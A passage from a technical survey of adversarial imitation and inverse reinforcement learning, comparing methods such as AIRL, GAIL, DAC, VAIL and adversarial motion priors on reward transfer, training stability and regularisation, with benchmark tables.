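| AIRL, state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with stored samples | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VAIL | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information about the input reaches the classifier. GAIL with stored samples trains the discriminator on data from all earlier policies, which should prevent forgetting. Storing samples helped on three tasks but lowered consistency on HalfCheetah. Consistency values well below 0.5, such as AIRL's 0.29 on HalfCheetah, mean that the learned reward usually rose when the true reward fell.

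Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward and learned faster. None of the other rewards produced a working policy. DARL's reward is always positive, so survival bias may have helped it on three of the tasks, but not on HalfCheetah.

State-only AIRL did no better than GAIL in this test, although AIRL is designed to learn a transferable reward. This is the strongest evidence here against structured discriminators. Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to SAC, but that cannot explain this result because Luo and colleagues used PPO throughout. However, two of their choices may have put AIRL at a disadvantage. First, the expert's recordings came from a deterministic policy, which does not fit the maximum-entropy model. AIRL's f is supposed to learn the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is not finite for a deterministic expert in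 a continuous task. Second, the reward network g had three hidden layers, whereas Fu and colleagues used a linear function for their control tasks. A larger network has more freedom to fit details of the training environment. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Luo and colleagues' version of AIRL than against the structured discriminator itself.

DARL tries to make the reward less dependent on the dynamics by encoding the state and action separately and adding a penalty, with weight η, for information about the next state s′ in the encodings. In a deterministic environment, a reward that depends on state and action can contain the shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only if the network can predict s′. On HalfCheetah, a reward learned without the penalty (η = 0) could teach a new policy in the original environment but taught it nothing under changed gravity, so information about the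 next state was part of what tied the reward to the original dynamics.

The state helps to predict the next state and often describes the goal, so if η is too large, the restriction makes the encodings lose information that the reward needs. Luo and colleagues used values from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker2d to 1 on Ant, and they found the results sensitive to the choice. A user who doesn't know the true reward would have no obvious way to choose η. When Luo and colleagues changed the damping of the joints as well as gravity, training with DARL's reward on Ant did much worse than reusing GAIL's old policy without further training.

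### Measuring the distance to the true reward

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that retraining can make a good reward look bad if the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad reward look good if its faults do not affect the test environment. Suppose a user wants the corridor robot to go to the charger, or to wait on square 1 if it can't, and above all to avoid the staircase. A learned reward that ranks the charger first, the staircase second and square 1 last will send the robot to the charger, so the test will not reveal the error. If someone then blocks the way to the charger, the robot will go down the stairs.

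Comparing the learned reward with the true one avoids both problems, but a simple comparison fails because of shaping. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the true rewards for the three steps to the right are 0, 0 and 1. If Φ is 0, 3, 3 and 0 on squares 1 to 4, the shaped rewards are 2.7, −0.3 and −2. The direct walk still returns 0.81 and the optimal policy is the same, but the correlation between the two sets of rewards is −0.78.

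Gleave and colleagues therefore remove the shaping before they compare rewards. Their measure is called the EPIC distance, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, whether or not the environment allows that transition. The reward R(s, a, s′) is replaced by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γ × (average of m over all states).

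If someone shapes R with a function Φ, then the reward for leaving s falls by Φ(s), and so does m(s), apart from a constant. Subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The term γm(s′) cancels the γΦ(s′) that shaping adds, and the last term removes the constant. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same C. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions of C over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for rewards that are equivalent up to shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *STARC* (2023) shows that this equals half the straight-line distance between the two normalised rewards, but only if the transitions used to compute m and those used to compute ρ come from the same distribution, a point on which Gleave and colleagues' definition is somewhat ambiguous.

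Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees good behaviour even under dynamics that nobody has tested. If a policy is optimal for the learned reward, the return it loses under the true reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (distance) / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the chosen transitions cover the ones that the two optimal policies make. The guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny. With 16 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, K can be as large as 1,024, so the bound is 163,840 times the distance for a reward of size 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than about 10. A large distance also doesn't guarantee a large loss, since a reward far from the true one does no harm in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect.

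Choosing the transitions for EPIC is also harder with a discriminator reward. EPIC works best when they include every transition that might occur in a new environment, but the discriminator has seen only those from the expert and the learner, so its output on any others is extrapolation. A large distance might therefore reflect transitions that will never occur, but a narrower set could miss ones that matter after the dynamics change.

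In 2026, Chen and colleagues used a simpler comparison, computing the correlation between each learned reward and the true one on the same samples of states and actions, without removing shaping. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. The averages below cover six tasks: the three mazes, the kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block, and turning a pen with a robot hand.

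| Method | Type | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | No discriminator | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL | No discriminator | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO | GAIL with a diffusion model | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | Structured discriminator | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DRAIL | GAIL with a diffusion model | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| IQ-Learn | No discriminator | 0.53 | 0.64 |

AIRL's Pearson correlation ranged from 0.44 on the kitchen to 0.77 on the largest maze. On average, it was fourth of the nine methods in the full comparison, ahead of several that use no discriminator. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that discriminator rewards contain no information about the goal. A constant reward would have no correlation with the true one, so the discriminators in DIFO and DRAIL must have retained some information, perhaps because training stopped before their outputs reached 1/2. AIRL ranked between DIFO and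 DRAIL, so the results also give no evidence that a structured discriminator recovers the goal better than an unstructured one.

However, these correlations are an imperfect measure of reward quality. The corridor example shows that a reward equivalent to the true one can have a strongly negative correlation with it, so Chen and colleagues' measure may give a method a low score merely for learning a shaped reward. A high correlation does not guarantee success either. LFIRL's reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 on the smallest maze and 0.84 on the largest, but with its default settings, the policies trained on these rewards reached the goal 98% of the time in the smallest and 31% in the largest. Either SAC could not optimise a good reward over the longer distance, or small errors in the reward mattered more in the largest maze.

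### Which inputs drive the reward

In a small environment, researchers can plot the reward. *f-IRL* does this for a point that starts in the bottom-left corner of a square room and should visit every part of it equally often. Places far from the start are harder to reach, so a reward that produces even coverage has to rise with distance from the corner. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL rose this way. The discriminators of GAIL and a similar method, f-MAX, showed a different pattern, which would not lead to even coverage. The plots that the paper discusses do not include AIRL, so this is evidence only against unstructured discriminators.

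Plotting is impossible when the input is an image. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) adapted AIRL to play games from the screen. After the usual processing, the input for an Atari game has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the MuJoCo humanoid. A large input gives the discriminator many accidental details it can use to recognise a recording. The study had only eight recordings per game, all from a policy trained with PPO on the true reward.

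To test whether the discriminator relied on such details, Tucker and colleagues showed it new recordings from the same expert. These differ from the training recordings only by chance, so a discriminator that had learned what distinguishes the expert should treat both alike. Once the policy imitates well, the discriminator should attribute about half of the new samples to the learner. A higher share means that it has memorised the training recordings. They found this overfitting on both games they studied, Catcher and Enduro. Training the discriminator on more of the learner's data reduced the overfitting sharply but did not eliminate it.

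They also trained an autoencoder on frames from random play to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, and fed the compressed frames to the discriminator. Ordinary autoencoders tend to lose small objects such as a moving ball, so theirs first assigns each pixel to a type of object. On Enduro, a racing game, the discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 samples of compressed frames than with about 16,800 samples of raw images. This is direct evidence that irrelevant detail in the input was driving the reward. The problem applies to any discriminator, since the structured formula does not stop a network from memorising its data.

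Less overfitting did not always lead to better play. In Catcher, where a paddle has to catch falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert, and nearly all of the improvement came from the larger dataset. Neither compressing the frames nor leaving the action out of the reward made a difference. In Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points and the unmodified version scored 0, the same as a random policy. With more data, the policy scored some points and learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. Tucker and colleagues also kept the mean and spread of the rewards constant as the discriminator changed, because the policy's estimates of future reward would otherwise go out of date.

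*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) summarises this work as showing that the leading IRL methods of the time failed on Atari games, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Tucker and colleagues' own conclusion was less harsh. They thought the approach could learn suitable rewards if training became more stable. Their experiment cannot settle the disagreement, because they scored the policy trained alongside the reward and never trained a new one on the frozen reward. A low score may therefore mean that the discriminator did not capture the expert's goal or that the policy could not adapt to a changing reward. Enduro itself was not too hard for PPO, which had learned to play it from the true reward. Chirra and colleagues have since used adversarial imitation successfully on simplified Atari-style games,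 which suggests that the Enduro result reflects one early implementation on large images more than discriminator rewards in general.

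## Making adversarial training stable and sample-efficient

The policy in Tucker and colleagues' Enduro experiment may have failed because it could not adapt to a changing reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem because its reward is fixed. Researchers have proposed many remedies for this and other training problems, but most of the evidence for each comes from the paper that introduced it, and other teams have retested only some.

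### Why training is difficult

Every discriminator update changes the reward. If D for a state-action pair falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the policy improves, GAIL's reward for that pair falls from 2.3 to 0.69, and any value estimates learned from the old rewards are wrong. This makes it hard to benefit from a good starting policy. When Orsini and colleagues started from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, the policy usually got worse quickly because the discriminator and the value network were still untrained. Starting from a cloned policy gave very little overall gain in most tasks.

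A discriminator that separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's too easily gives no useful reward. Early in training, the policy may never reach the states in the expert demonstrations. The optimal discriminator then outputs 0 for everything the policy does, so GAIL's reward is 0 for every action. A weak discriminator is also a problem because it rewards poor behaviour.

Small datasets add to the problem because a discriminator can memorise the recordings. With four recordings, Ho and Ermon's discriminator had only about 200 expert state-action pairs to learn from.

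The last difficulty is the number of interactions with the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues report that GAIL needs up to 25 million steps on the MuJoCo benchmarks, or about 10 million with PPO in place of TRPO. A physical robot that takes 50 steps per second would have to run continuously for almost six days to take 25 million steps.

### Reusing old samples

GAIL uses each batch of the policy's experience once and then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), stores all of it in a replay buffer. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's state-action pairs from those in the buffer, and TD3, an off-policy algorithm, trains the policy on the stored transitions. DAC computes rewards with the latest discriminator each time it draws a transition, instead of storing them, so the policy never learns from an outdated reward.

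The stored samples come from many earlier policies, while GAIL's objective concerns only the current one. In theory, the discriminator's loss should therefore weight each stored pair by

(probability of the pair under the current policy) / (probability of the pair in the buffer).

Kostrikov and colleagues left these weights out because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the updates very noisy. Suppose the expert takes two routes equally often and so does the current policy, but 90% of the buffer comes from route A. The discriminator should output D = 1/2 for both routes. Without the weights, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.36 for A and 0.83 for B, so GAIL's rewards are 0.44 and 1.79, and the policy shifts too far toward B until the buffer evens out. The correct weights would be 0.56 for A and 5 for B, so each sample from B would count nine times as much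 as one from A.

DAC worked well without the weights. With four recordings per task and ten random seeds, it needed about a tenth as many interactions as GAIL on average. Within the first million steps, it outperformed GAIL on every MuJoCo task in the comparison. Leaving out the weights may even help, because the policy's early mistakes stay in the discriminator's training data, so the discriminator is less likely to lose its ability to recognize them.

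Orsini and colleagues independently found the same gain. They compared PPO with three off-policy algorithms (TD3, SAC and D4PG) across thousands of configurations. All three needed far fewer steps than PPO and performed about equally well. Keeping all past experience in the buffer usually worked best.

The gain is in imitation, however, and it may make recovering a reward harder. AIRL's discriminator uses the current policy's action probabilities, which do not apply to samples from earlier policies. In Orsini and colleagues' tests, including these probabilities significantly reduced performance, mainly because they worked badly with SAC. Zhang and colleagues had also found that rewards learned with SAC did not transfer well.

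### Gradient penalties

A discriminator that reuses a few demonstrations many times can overfit easily, so Kostrikov and colleagues added a gradient penalty to its loss. The penalty limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change between an expert sample and a policy sample. In Orsini and colleagues' version, it is

w × (‖∇ℓ(x)‖ − m)².

Here ℓ is the discriminator's log-odds, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the input, and w is the strength of the penalty. The target slope m is usually 0 or 1, and x is a random point on the line between an expert sample and a policy sample.

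Suppose a policy sample is 0.5 away from an expert sample, and the log-odds stay at −5 until a distance of 0.1 from the expert, then rise to 5 over the remaining distance. A policy that moves halfway toward the expert gets no extra reward. The slope over the last 0.1 is 100, so with w = m = 1 the penalty there is 9,801. If training makes the slope 1 everywhere between the two samples, D rises from 0.44 at the policy sample to 0.56 at the expert sample, and GAIL's reward rises from 0.58 to 0.83, so each small move toward the expert increases the policy's reward.

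*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) uses a simpler gradient penalty called R1, which averages ‖∇D‖² over the expert samples alone. Spectral normalisation instead limits the discriminator's slope by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that the outputs for two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs.

### Limiting the information

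*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa et al., 2018) instead limits how much information the classifier receives about each sample. An encoder network maps each state to the mean and spread of a 128-dimensional Gaussian, and the classifier receives only a random draw from it. The more these Gaussians differ between states, the more information gets through. The method measures this information as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each Gaussian and a standard Gaussian, and keeps it below 0.5. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit of information, so a limit this low makes perfect classification impossible.

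The loss enforces the limit through a penalty with weight β. After each update, β rises if the average divergence is above the limit and falls if it is below. Fixed values of β did worse than this adaptive β. Small ones gave the same results as GAIL, and large ones sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

Peng and colleagues tested VAIL, which is GAIL with this bottleneck, on a simulated humanoid that had to learn each skill by imitating one motion-capture clip of about 100 samples. The scores are the average joint-angle error in radians, so lower is better. Results for the adversarial methods are averages over three seeds.

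| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL + gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL + gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-written reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck reduced the error by about half or more on every skill except running, where GAIL already did well. With an added gradient penalty, VAIL did better than the hand-written reward on the dance and the run. Adding noise to the discriminator without limiting the information helped less. Peng and colleagues explain that the network can learn to make its internal signals so large that the noise no longer matters. In a separate test, only VAIL succeeded in training the humanoid to run using a video of a simulated character.

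They also added the bottleneck to AIRL to get VAIRL, and tested whether its learned reward transfers. They learned a reward in each of two mazes, Fu and colleagues' "C-maze" and an "S-maze" with two internal walls, then used it to train a new policy in a mirror image of that maze. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five runs.

| Source of the reward | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
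| GAIL | −24.6 ± 7.2 | 1.0 ± 1.3 |
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL + gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL without the limit (β = 0) | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL + gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert's return | −5.1 | 153.2 |

On the C-maze, a gradient penalty improved AIRL as much as the bottleneck did. Plain AIRL sometimes overfitted there, so its transfer result on this maze is sensitive to training details. On the S-maze, AIRL failed with or without the penalty, and VAIRL matched the expert only with the penalty. The difference on the S-maze between VAIRL with and without the information limit is small compared with the spread between runs, so much of the improvement may come from the encoder and its noise rather than the limit.

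Independent tests give less support to the claim that the bottleneck helps learn a reusable reward. In Luo, Cao and Yu's experiment with changed gravity, VAIL's reward did not produce a working policy on any of the four tasks, although they tested only the GAIL version. Orsini and colleagues did not include the bottleneck in their comparison.

### Other ways of measuring the gap

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is part of the reason an accurate discriminator is unhelpful. Suppose the expert's recordings show the robot resting on square 4 of the corridor, while the learner stays on square 1, 2 or 3. The divergence is log 2 in all three cases, so it does not show that square 3 is closer to square 4. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

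Wasserstein versions of GAIL, which Wang describes, replace the classifier with a function f that solves

maximise over f: (average of f over expert samples) − (average of f over policy samples),

where the slope of f may not exceed a fixed limit. The policy's reward is f. In the corridor, f can simply be the number of the square, which gives a higher reward for each step toward the charger. The limit on the slope is part of the method's definition, and the gradient penalty was first developed to enforce it. The distance also depends on how the states are described. Two points on either side of a wall have similar coordinates even if the route between them is long, so f can reward a robot for pressing against the wall.

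*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* proposed a variant of AIRL called FAIRL. If x is the log-odds, its reward is −x·e^x. For an optimal discriminator, e^x equals ρ_E/ρ, so the average reward under the policy is

Σ ρ × (−(ρ_E/ρ) log(ρ_E/ρ)) = −Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/ρ),

the negative of the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is large when the policy misses something the expert does, whereas the reverse divergence is large when the policy does something the expert doesn't.

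FAIRL's reward can become extreme, falling from 0.37 at x = −1 to −2.7 at x = 1 and −60 at x = 3. Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other formulas, mostly with off-policy algorithms, and that capping large rewards helped significantly. Chirra and colleagues later found that it did poorly on both their control tasks and their games.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave each method the same tuning budget. Their comparison included GMMIL, which has no discriminator network. GMMIL measures similarity with a fixed formula (a kernel), and its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the expert's pairs minus its average similarity to the policy's pairs. The scores are average returns over five seeds in the PyBullet simulator, and the expert recordings came from a partly trained agent.

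| Source of the policy | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |

GMMIL did best overall, although it needed more than 10 GB of memory, about ten times as much as the other methods. None of the three adversarial methods was clearly better than the others. Arulkumaran and Lillrank therefore recommend considering non-adversarial methods first.

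The experiment put the adversarial methods at a disadvantage in two ways. Each dataset held about 50,000 pairs, far more than the 200 with which GAIL had outperformed cloning. The experiment also used the log-odds reward for GAIL without absorbing states, a combination that encourages a robot to fall early and may explain GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper. On Walker2D, PPO scored only 536 even with the true reward, so it limited every method that relied on it.

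### The large ablation study

Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results show how much a comparison depends on its settings. Orsini and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence by choosing the settings at random. They first varied 57 settings across more than 120,000 agents, removed the options that clearly did badly, and then varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents. For each option, such as a particular regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

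Rescaling each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the task.

Regularising the discriminator was important only on the harder tasks, such as the humanoid and the simulated hand. On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), well-chosen settings gave excellent results, and regularisation helped little or not at all. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis had earlier concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, but they had tested only one configuration.

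Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, about as well as dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate of about one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Learning this slowly gives the discriminator less chance to become too accurate.

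Most imitation research uses demonstrations from a trained policy because they are easy to produce. Orsini and colleagues compared these with human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks.

| Choice | Recordings from a trained policy | Recordings from people |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
| Best input to the discriminator | States and actions, in most tasks | States without actions |
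| Best regulariser | Spectral normalisation | PUGAIL |
| Discriminator training | Size of the network matters less | Smaller networks and lower learning rates work better |

PUGAIL changes the loss to treat the policy's samples as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, rather than as uniformly bad. A discriminator may overfit more easily when the demonstrations come from people, because it can learn their habits. For example, a person may pause to think, so the same state can lead to either a pause or a useful action.

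Orsini and colleagues suspect that the best formula differs because the policy may be unable to match the human recordings exactly. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to AIRL's reward, becomes infinite if the policy visits a state that the expert never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which corresponds to GAIL's reward, never exceeds log 2. Two tasks are too few to establish which settings suit human data, but they show that rankings based on artificial recordings may not hold for human ones.

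### Damping the oscillations

None of these regularisers guarantees that training converges. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) used control theory to study this problem, modelling the discriminator and the policy as two quantities that change continuously and influence each other. They proved that GAIL with an entropy bonus cannot converge to the point where the policy matches the expert, because the bonus keeps the policy slightly more random than the expert.

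This result explains a bias in where training ends more than it explains oscillation. Without the bonus, the expert's policy is a resting point, but it can still be unstable. C-GAIL therefore adds to the discriminator's loss the penalty

(k/2) × (D − 1/2)²,

which pulls D toward 1/2 like a spring. With k = 10, the optimal output for a pair that only the expert produces is about 0.65 instead of 1. With k = 1, the optimum is still 1, but the gradient toward it is about half as strong once D is close to 1, so the discriminator takes longer to become certain.

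C-GAIL's stability proof applies to a simplified one-step problem. It also requires a second correction to the policy's loss, which contains the expert's action probabilities. The learner is trying to find these probabilities, so the practical method omits the correction and has no stability guarantee even for the one-step problem.

In experiments with four recordings and five seeds, adding the penalty to DAC made it converge about five times as fast on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and reduced the oscillations on Ant by a factor of about 10. The penalty helped at all three strengths tested, from 0.1 to 10. When Luo, Pearce and colleagues added it to ordinary GAIL, the final scores improved mainly on Ant, from 2,087 to 2,411, the expert's level. These results come from the team that designed the penalty.

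Luo, Pearce and colleagues also summarise earlier convergence theory. Minshuo Chen and colleagues proved in 2020 that GAIL converges to a stationary point, where the gradients are zero, but the policy there need not match the expert. Proofs that the policy will match the expert rely on strong assumptions, such as independent samples and linear dynamics, or a strongly concave objective. The 2025 bounds on adversarial imitation discussed earlier cover how many recordings an idealised algorithm needs, not whether the alternating updates used in practice will find the solution.

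### Diffusion models as discriminators

Another approach replaces the classifier with a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to a sample. Its error is lower for samples that resemble its training data. *DiffAIL* (2023) builds this error into the discriminator to help it generalise beyond the recordings. In *SD2AIL*'s (2025) version, D is the average of exp(−error) over the noise levels. An error of 0.2 gives 0.82 and an error of 2 gives 0.14. *SD2AIL* also adds synthetic demonstrations from a diffusion model to the recordings.

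Training the diffusion model once on the expert's data and using its error as a fixed reward would solve the problem of a changing reward, but it is risky. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) explains that a policy can find states where the frozen model happens to have a low error even though they look nothing like the expert's. Its method, DIFO, therefore keeps training the model on both the expert's and the policy's transitions. The model also receives a label that marks a transition as the expert's or the policy's, and its errors under the two labels should differ.

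DRAIL, also from 2024, turns the two errors into a probability:

D = sigmoid(error with the policy's label − error with the expert's label).

If the errors are 0.9 and 0.2, D is 0.67. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapted this formula to pairs of successive states and describes DRAIL as less prone to overfitting than an ordinary discriminator. The paper shows that others have adopted DRAIL, but it does not independently test this advantage. In the 2026 comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the rewards from DIFO and DRAIL matched the true reward about as well as AIRL's. Using a diffusion model therefore did not clearly improve the reward, although it may make imitation more stable.

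### Searching for a reward formula

Chirra and colleagues used the language-model search described earlier to change only the reward formula, leaving the discriminator as it was. The search took about three hours with GPT-4.1-mini and scored each formula by the Wasserstein distance between the trained policy's behaviour and the expert's. On *Space Invaders*, the best formula reduced this distance by 20% compared with GAIL's.

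They attribute the gain to how little the new formula rewards poor behaviour. During training, most of the policy's samples had log-odds between −1 and 0, and values near −2 were typical of random play. At −2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, or 18% of its value at 0, while the new formula gives 0.002, less than 1% of its value at 0. Policies trained with the new formula also became less random, much like a policy trained on the true reward.

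The advantage depended on how the discriminator was regularised. The table shows average normalised scores on three games, where 1 is the expert's level.

| Regulariser | GAIL's formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The new formula did better than GAIL's with three of the five options. But GAIL's formula without any regulariser scored 0.85, the same as the new formula with the gradient penalty that Chirra and colleagues used in their main experiments. Spectral normalisation was the worst choice for GAIL on these games, although it was the best regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' control tasks and Chirra and colleagues had taken their settings from that study.

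A second search on *Space Invaders* produced formulas of nearly the same shape, and a search on *Breakout* ranked the original formula in its top five. The result is therefore not an accident of one search, though the same team ran all the searches. The formula does not correspond to any of the usual divergences, so the theory that links GAIL's reward to matching the expert does not cover it.

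## Adversarial motion priors in animation and legged robots

Animators and robotics researchers use adversarial imitation to make simulated characters and robots move naturally. They can usually write a simple reward for the task, such as moving at a chosen speed, but a reward for natural movement is much harder to write. An adversarial motion prior (AMP) is a discriminator that learns this second reward from recorded motion, and the policy trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards.

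### Imitating motion capture without actions

Motion capture records an actor's poses but not the muscle forces that produce them. The usual way to imitate a recording in a physics simulator is motion tracking, which rewards the character at every step for matching the pose in the corresponding frame. Tracking copies single clips closely, but it needs a hand-designed measure of pose error that suits every skill. With many clips, it also needs a motion planner to choose which one the character should follow at each moment.

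Behavioural cloning and the original GAIL cannot learn from motion capture because both need the expert's actions, which motion capture does not record. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) showed that a discriminator can work from states alone. In their first test, a simulated two-legged walker imitated a trained policy whose actions were known, and giving the discriminator these actions did not help. Merel and colleagues explain that if the environment is deterministic and every joint has a motor, two successive states determine the action between them. If the imitator's body differs from the demonstrator's, the actions can even mislead the imitator, because the same action affects each body differently.

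Merel and colleagues trained a humanoid with 56 controllable joint angles on less than 30 seconds of recorded walking. The recordings were noisy, and in some frames the body floated above the floor or sank into it. When the discriminator received everything that the policy observed, the arms moved jerkily. The motion improved greatly when the discriminator received only the body's velocities and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. The humanoid also learned to walk like a drunk and like a chicken, each from a single clip of about ten seconds, although not every clip worked.

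To train a policy to get up from the ground, Merel and colleagues added a small reward for having the head at standing height. Some training runs produced a policy that stood up, fell and stood up again in a loop. The imitation reward may have encouraged this, since a policy that falls can get up again and earn the reward for doing so twice.

### The AMP discriminator and its reward

These early results looked much less natural than motion tracking. VAIL narrowed the gap, but it imitated only one clip per policy, because the policy and discriminator had to stay synchronised with the recording. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed this restriction and added a task. The character's reward at each step is

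r = w_G × r_G + w_S × r_S,

where r_G is the task reward, r_S is the style reward from the discriminator, and the two weights were both 0.5 in all their task experiments.

The discriminator receives two successive states. Each consists of the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the angle and speed of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, all measured relative to the character's body. The discriminator does not receive the actions, the character's location in the world or any information about the task. The same clips can therefore be used for many tasks, and a task can be trained with different sets of clips.

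AMP's discriminator outputs an unbounded score, here also called D, instead of a probability. It learns by minimising

L(D) = (average of (D − 1)² over transitions from the clips) + (average of (D + 1)² over transitions from the policy) + (w/2) × (average of ‖∇D‖² over transitions from the clips).

The first two terms train the score toward 1 for the clips and −1 for the policy. The last is a gradient penalty with w = 10, which flattens the score around the clips so that the policy does not overshoot them. The style reward is

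r_S = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²).

Scores of 1, 0 and −1 earn 1, 0.75 and 0.

This score is closely related to GAIL's discriminator. If P is the probability an optimal classifier assigns to a transition coming from the clips, the best least-squares score is 2P − 1, and the style reward becomes 1 − (1 − P)². When the policy matches the clips, P is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is 0.75 at every step. No policy can average more than this against its own optimal discriminator.

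Peng and colleagues chose the least-squares loss because the usual sigmoid output saturates, which can hamper the policy's training. A sigmoid classifier that already separates reference motions from the policy's motions can keep lowering its loss by making its log-odds ever more extreme, while the least-squares loss rises if a score overshoots its target. But a least-squares discriminator that separates the motions perfectly still gives the policy a score of −1 and no reward, so AMP also depends on the gradient penalty.

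Training repeats these steps:

1. Start the character in a pose drawn at random from the clips, run the policy and compute the combined reward for every step.
2. Update the discriminator on transitions from the clips and from a buffer of the policy's past experience.
3. Update the policy with PPO on the new trajectories.

### A reward for staying upright

In most of the tasks, an episode ends if any part of the character except its feet touches the ground. The style reward is never negative, so it has the survival bias described earlier. In the single-clip experiments, the policy acted 30 times per second for up to 20 seconds, or 600 steps. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0, the style reward is 0.75 per step, so a character that stays up for the whole episode gets a total of 450, and one that falls after a second gets 22.5.

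This bias suits walking and running but can prevent the character from learning acrobatics. When Peng and colleagues trained the humanoid on a clip of a front flip, it learned to shuffle forward without falling. If the shuffle has a score of −0.8, the character receives a reward of 0.19 per step, or 114 over a full episode. An attempted flip with a score of 0.5 gives 0.94 per step, but only 28 in total if the character falls after one second. Flipping would give more reward than shuffling only if the character landed its flips fairly reliably.

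Motion tracking can avoid this trap by ending the episode when the character's pose strays too far from the clip. AMP cannot, because it has no matching frame to compare the pose with. Peng and colleagues switched off the rule that ends an episode when the body touches the ground for rolling and getting up after a fall, since both require that contact.

### Experiments with simulated characters

Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom, a Tyrannosaurus with 59 and a dog with 64. Training each policy took 100 to 300 million steps, or about 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. The table shows some of the humanoid's scores, averaged over three training runs, where 0 is the lowest possible task return and 1 is the highest.

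| Task | Clips | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Move in a given direction at a given speed | Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Move in a given direction at a given speed | Running only | 0.63 |
| Move in a given direction at a given speed | Walking only | 0.46 |
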